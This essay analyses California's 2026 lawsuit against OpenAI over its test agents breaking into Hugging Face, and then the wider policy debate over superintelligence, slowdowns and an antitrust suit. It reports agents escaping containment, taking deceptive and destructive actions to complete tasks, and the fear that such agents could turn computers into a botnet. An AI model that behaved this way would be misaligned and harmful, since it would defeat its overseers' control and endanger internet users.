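Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. Because the defendants are OpenAI entities, the suit does not require the law to recognise AI systems as electronic persons. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI, which he blames on the press and OpenAI's own statements. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, deliberately removed their protections for testing, put them in an environment with known kinds of weakness, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out. He also alleges that OpenAI had meanwhile assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control.

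To show that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, the state has to describe what the models tend to do. Bonta alleges that OpenAI was well aware that the models take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions to complete their assigned tasks". Critics expect such goal-directed language to excuse companies, but here it supports the case against OpenAI, because a company has more difficulty claiming surprise the better people can predict its model's behaviour from the model's goals.

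Bonta also alleges that the models "do not behave predictably". This can be consistent with "entirely foreseeable", because a developer may foresee that a model could cause harm without being able to predict the details. By early July, OpenAI had good reason to expect that agents would get onto the internet and misuse what they found there, because they had already done so. An attack by 700 agents working together was probably harder to foresee. One of the outside investigators published a personal essay titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and called the episode "a major warning shot".

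The two sides also disagree about when OpenAI found out. Bonta alleges that, by the company's own account, it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August account, OpenAI writes that its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and it then notified Hugging Face. Either way, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days earlier.

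The state is relying on two laws. One bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Part of the evidence for deception is that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators, according to Xinhua. The other law covers public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. This claim may be harder to prove. The intruders got into five customer datasets at Hugging Face, and OpenAI maintains that its own customers were unaffected, so the state has to rely largely on the danger to everyone else on the internet.

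Bonta wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders that would force OpenAI to change its practices. The civil penalties are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe only $400,000 in all, about what METR estimates it used in computing credits to investigate the break-in. If it counted every misled customer instead, the total could be enormous.

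Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, and promised to keep working with the attorney general. His first point is largely true. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed break-ins by their models by early August, according to Common Dreams, and in Meta's case a contractor had given the model internet access by mistake. But a lab should plan for a problem that every lab has identified, so the defence somewhat helps the state's argument about foreseeability.

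OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself "and for the world", and stressed that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". That is accurate, and it also presents the problem as extending well beyond one company. Bonta rejects rogue AI as an excuse for what happened in July, but he uses a very similar fear as a reason for the court to act. To show urgency, he cites the race towards recursive self-improvement and a warning by current and former OpenAI employees of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

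News outlets had reported no ruling by early December, so the allegations remain untested. Bonta's office began investigating in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30. The office complains that OpenAI has since handed over little beyond public information, its own blog posts and redacted messages. If the case goes ahead, the state could demand through the court the records of OpenAI's safeguards and decisions that METR had agreed not to examine.

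## Superintelligence in the policy disputes of late 2026

On 25 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Sam Altman said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity." On 6 December he told another podcast that people were "on the eve of the singularity". Between the two interviews, the head of Anthropic, a Nobel laureate, the leaders of more than twenty countries and the president of the United States also cited the power or nearness of advanced AI to argue for conflicting policies.

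### Good news in July

Altman presented his July remark as good news. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he meant that AI can now improve itself, which would bring very rapid progress. He said he had been waiting for this all his life and expected it to be "hugely positive". He also called some other companies' visions "quite terrifying" and promised to push against them. He named no company, but a month earlier Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed letting the government block the release of unsafe AI.

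Self-improvement alone does not make the outcome good, since it could speed up work on weapons as well as medicine. Altman's promise is also hard to reconcile with the usual meaning of the singularity, because a chief executive can't guarantee the outcome of events that have become too fast for people to foresee or control. AI was already speeding up research inside the leading companies that summer, but people still ran the research and could measure the effect, so "in the singularity" was an exaggeration.

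### Amodei's case for slowing down

By early September, some of the people building AI were publicly hoping for slower development. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until there were shared safety standards. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the whole industry to slow down.

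One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. He feared that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, which did little damage, but he argued that a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group might take over the entire internet by turning computers into a botnet, a network of machines under an intruder's control.

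Amodei argued separately that a delay would help, since those reasons, if correct, establish only that there is a danger. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for one, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. It would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". The models of 2026 can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believed that even an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

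Amodei wanted a slower pace, not a halt, and proposed three steps:

1. Every leading AI company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, and that Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right". Seven weeks earlier, Altman had welcomed AI's self-improvement as the moment he had been waiting for.

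### Hinton and the senators

Geoffrey Hinton made a similar case to members of Congress a few days later. Senator Bernie Sanders had invited him to speak on 16 September, along with Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) describes the event as a private briefing for both parties.

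Hinton argued that AI now designs better AI and that this will get out of control unless people act. He thought perhaps only a year was left to put safeguards in place, and he wanted development to slow down. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Hinton'dan yapay zeka uyarısı*, he also said that people used to expect superintelligence in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 or 20, and that many researchers now expect it within a few years.

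He was right about many researchers, but not about all experts. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still expected AGI around the middle of the century, though it was also underestimating AI's progress in programming. Shrinking forecasts show that progress has surprised forecasters, but not how much time is left, so Hinton's one year is better understood as a warning than as a measurement.

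Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He put the chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50% (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He said people would then be like the board of directors of a company whose entire staff is AI, relying on the AI's own explanations to understand events that were happening faster and faster. His worry about relying on those explanations would be just as serious if automation came in 2035.

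Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much tougher policy than Amodei's, a bill that would ban superintelligence. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

### Trump at the United Nations

Shortly before the United Nations General Assembly's annual debate, leaders of more than 20 countries warned that advanced AI could develop faster than people's ability to control it and called for binding safety measures. According to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026), neither the United States nor China signed. Most of the leading developers are based in those two countries, so the signatories could restrict what AI companies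 sold in the signatories' markets but had little power over how fast those companies trained new models.

On 22 September, President Donald Trump told the assembly that his country rejected international control of AI, which he called a "globalist scheme". He also announced that all US government documents would now call the technology "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reports that Trump had been polling his followers on social media about a new name, and that "superior intelligence" won at least one poll.

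Like Amodei and Hinton, Trump based his argument on the power of AI, which he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. Stan (2026), in *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", and reports that he claimed a large lead over China. If winning matters that much and the United States is ahead, slowing down looks foolish. Trump promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in".

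He answered the warnings mainly by attacking the people who made them. He said they were the same people who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. But the best-known warnings that month came from AI researchers and executives, who are not known for climate forecasts. Even if they were, the comparison would not support his argument, because scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet.

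Walker could not determine whether Trump meant superintelligence in its existing sense, and the White House did not immediately reply to her. In his usage, the word covers all AI, including spam filters. A term that broad can't identify the systems that Sanders and Casar want to ban, and it would make their bill sound like a ban on AI in general. Trump may not have intended this effect. Walker links the new name to protests over data centres, fears about jobs, and advisers' warnings that public distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterm elections.

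### Whether the new name took effect

The new name reached at least one official title. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, cites a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". This does not show that every agency has changed its documents, and existing laws will refer to "artificial intelligence" until Congress amends them.

The accord's recommendations are more surprising than its name, because Trump had promised not to rein AI in. According to Amodei, it advocates industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators, which meant that the White House now favoured letting outsiders inspect the companies that build AI. Amodei also praises the White House for establishing a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which it announced in September, the same month as the speech. The speech alone would not have led anyone to expect either measure,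 although Trump's rejection of global control evidently left room for an arrangement between two governments.

### Altman in December

By the end of November, Amodei and Altman both wanted limits on recursive self-improvement. Amodei's second essay outlines a law that includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced AI. At about the same time, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how much smarter than people AI may become.

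Altman explained his reasons in the interview of 6 December, on a podcast run by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He expected the next models to invent things that had been impossible before, perhaps even nanobots or space elevators. But he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people. According to Tom Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, he reasoned that "things that we can't understand may also be harder for us to control". *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he therefore wanted the labs to share limits on how fast and how far self-improvement may go, though as a natural "accelerationist" he regretted this conclusion. He did not think the limits had to last forever, because he expected people to get smarter too.

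Altman had moved the singularity from the present to the near future even as AI advanced. He may have meant in July that AI had begun to help improve itself, and in December the point at which it does so without people. The term has no agreed threshold, so nobody could prove him wrong either time.

His policy position changed more clearly, from resisting other companies' frightening visions to supporting a limit much like Amodei's. His estimate of how close the singularity was can't explain the change, since in July he had thought it even closer. Between the two interviews, investigators published their findings on the Hugging Face break-in and California sued OpenAI. Either event or the new models might have influenced him, but his public remarks don't show which did.

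### What decides between racing and slowing down

| Speaker | Claim about the technology | Further premise, stated or implied | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, July | AI has begun to improve itself | Its makers can steer the results | Resist "terrifying" alternatives |
| Amodei, September | Self-improvement has begun, and agents already misbehave | An extra year or two of research would make control much more likely | Slow down and admit outside evaluators |
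| Hinton, September | AI designs better AI | It will get out of control unless people act | Slow down |
| Leaders of more than 20 countries, September | AI may develop faster than people's ability to control it | Voluntary promises are not enough | Binding international measures |
| Trump, September | AI will be bigger than the industrial revolution | Whoever wins the race can control the prize | Encourage AI and reject global control |
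| Altman, December | The singularity is about to begin | People may be unable to control what they can't understand | Common limits on self-improvement |

All of these speakers think AI is, or could soon be, enormously powerful, so that belief can't explain why they disagree. Their positions depend on whether they think the first country to build superintelligence could control it. If it could, slowing down risks losing a great advantage, but if nobody can control superintelligence, no country wins by building it first.

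A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a country that races is certain to get there first, and has a chance p of keeping control of what it builds. If it slows down, it has a better chance q of keeping control, but there is also a chance r that a rival gets there first, which the country counts as a failure. Slowing down is then the better choice if

(1 − r)·q > p

If q is 90% and r is 30%, slowing down succeeds 63% of the time. Someone who thinks a racing country has a 95% chance of keeping control should race, and someone who puts that chance at 40% should slow down, even if they agree about when superintelligence will arrive and how powerful it will be. The date matters only if it changes one of the three numbers. If an agreement with the rival lowered r to 10%, slowing down would succeed 81% of the time.

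Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax, which amounts to putting p close to 100%. Altman evidently put p much lower in December. Amodei appears to think that p is too low and that a year or two of extra work would raise q considerably. But he also takes r seriously, and his position shows that someone can believe in a race and still want to slow down. He wants to keep restrictions on exports to China, and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

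The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, disagrees with Amodei about how long it will take to make AI safe. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries probably need an agreement. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. If Lifland is right, q rises so slowly that a year or two of delay in one country achieves little.

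The belief that superintelligence will be powerful and is near can also support trusting a particular company. If superintelligence is coming whatever one company does, it may be better for a careful company to lead. In Amodei's version of this argument, which he calls a "race to the top", a leading company shows that caution and profit are compatible, and others copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

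This argument holds only if the company is more careful than its rivals and remains so under commercial pressure, which outsiders can't take on trust. Joe Benton, who had left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but they risk taking part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton was not satisfied with relying on the companies' own caution and left to hold them to account.

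### The case that such talk serves its speakers

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power" in his *Noema* essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He argues that executives who warn of a godlike machine look like the only people able to protect humanity from it, so governments and investors give them money, light regulation and authority. Meanwhile, the public pays less attention to present harms, such as the algorithmic surveillance of warehouse workers. He adds that the familiar forecast of AGI in five to 20 years helps companies raise money now and answer for the results later.

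O'Sullivan's best example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour, employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them along with Altman. He returned, and board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set talk of saving humanity aside when it conflicts with the interests of capital. The episode does show that a board with a mission to protect humanity could not overrule the company's main investor and staff, though employees may have had other reasons for supporting Altman.

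O'Sullivan's evidence about regulation is less convincing. He complains that President Biden's 2023 executive order placed its strongest obligations on developers of the largest models, but those are the companies that were supposed to gain from light regulation. He also cites Stanislaw Ulam's memoir to attribute the idea of machines that improve their own design to John von Neumann, but Ulam did not mention that idea. The mistake makes the idea's history look longer and more continuous than it was.

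Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, make a related case from a close reading of 31 texts by prominent technology commentators, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. Thirteen texts were by enthusiasts, ten by people who expected catastrophe and five by critics, and three presented several views. They found four recurring themes:

- Writers treat human and artificial intelligence as comparable, and suggest that AI affects everyone equally.
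- They describe AI as acting by itself and leave out the people who develop it.
- They make economic assumptions that support particular political interests.
- They describe the future in ways that leave less room for democratic decisions.

The study's sample is small and deliberately chosen, so it can't show how common these habits are. The study also covers texts and not their readers, so its conclusion about democracy is an argument about what such language implies. In the autumn of 2026, Hinton's one-year deadline helped to put AI before legislators, but it would also leave them very little time, given that the EU's AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law. Trump's argument gives the study's conclusion stronger support, because he used the race with China as a reason to have no international rules at all.

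In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded each sentence of 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025 for excessive trust in technology as the solution to social problems. One score subtracted signs of scepticism from signs of this trust, and another measured how evenly a text balanced the two. The texts varied widely, and the differences between executives grew after ChatGPT's release. A common tactic was to acknowledge a risk and then propose more technology as the answer.

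Amodei's essays only partly fit that pattern. He opens the first with cures for disease, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is frustrated that Amodei always begins with AI's great potential and asserts that all will go well if everyone does their job. But Amodei then asks for inspectors and speed limits, which restrain technology.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. In Karpf's view, the company was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and it would have an advantage if the government required other companies to adopt tests that Anthropic already used. Karpf adds that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

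Karpf also doubts that the embedded evaluators would be independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to admit those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators paid by Anthropic's investors would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. If somebody else paid them a fifth of what Anthropic's engineers earn, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. METR's experience supports Karpf, since METR could study the Hugging Face break-in only after agreeing not to assess OpenAI's safeguards. However, Amodei had asked governments to require other companies to admit evaluators, and by November he was outlining a law. The charge that he wants the industry to regulate itself is therefore too strong, though the details of the law would determine whether the evaluators had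 any real power.

### Why interest does not refute the claim

A chief executive's financial interest affects how much listeners should learn from a statement, but it doesn't make the statement false. If Altman would have announced the singularity whether or not it was near, his announcement is not evidence either way. Listeners then need other evidence, such as METR's measurements of how much AI speeds up research, which are the same whoever quotes them.

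Some people with the same worry don't have the same interest. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has since said he wanted to speak freely about AI's dangers. Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. As O'Sullivan would point out, they are not completely independent witnesses, because they come from the same research community and have read the same arguments. But it would be odd to explain a former employee's call for a pause as an advertisement for the company he left.

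Some proposals would also be very expensive for AI companies. A company that hoped to sell superintelligence would lose its most valuable future product under the Sanders and Casar bill, and its executives could go to prison if they carried on. Lifland's pause would stop research that companies are spending enormous sums on. O'Sullivan's account explains why executives might talk about superintelligence, but not why people outside the companies would use the same premise to demand an end to their business.

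A company's sincerity is harder to judge when it supports a slowdown that would apply to every company, because this could save all of them money while protecting whichever was in front. Amodei promotes his plan partly by saying that developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Better evidence of sincerity would be a step that a company took alone and that cost it money. In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of its Mythos model because the model could get around cybersecurity protections. The decision probably cost it some sales, but it was also excellent publicity, and by June the company had made an equally powerful model available to some customers.

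### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

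Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers then get less for their money. A company may still decide on its own to slow down, even if its rivals do the same. The subscribers therefore have to show an agreement, not just that several executives held the same opinion. They can point to Pachocki's hope for voluntary slowdowns and to how quickly Altman and Musk answered Amodei. But Altman promised only to admit outside evaluators, which does not by itself delay any product, and Musk's "Dario is right" did not commit him to anything.

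Amodei had already written that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wanted the government to consider antitrust waivers so that companies could set safety standards together. Altman thought safety work did not have to wait for a waiver. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

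The subscribers and critics such as Karpf suspect that the companies would gain from a slowdown, but they want different remedies. Karpf wants the government to impose stricter rules, while the subscribers object to competitors restraining themselves together. A law that set the same speed limit for every company would largely meet both objections, since the companies would be obeying the government rather than one another. Until then, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage executives from publicly endorsing a rival's safety proposal. If the case goes far enough, the subscribers could obtain internal messages from September, which could show whether the executives had agreed to slow down or had only said that somebody should.
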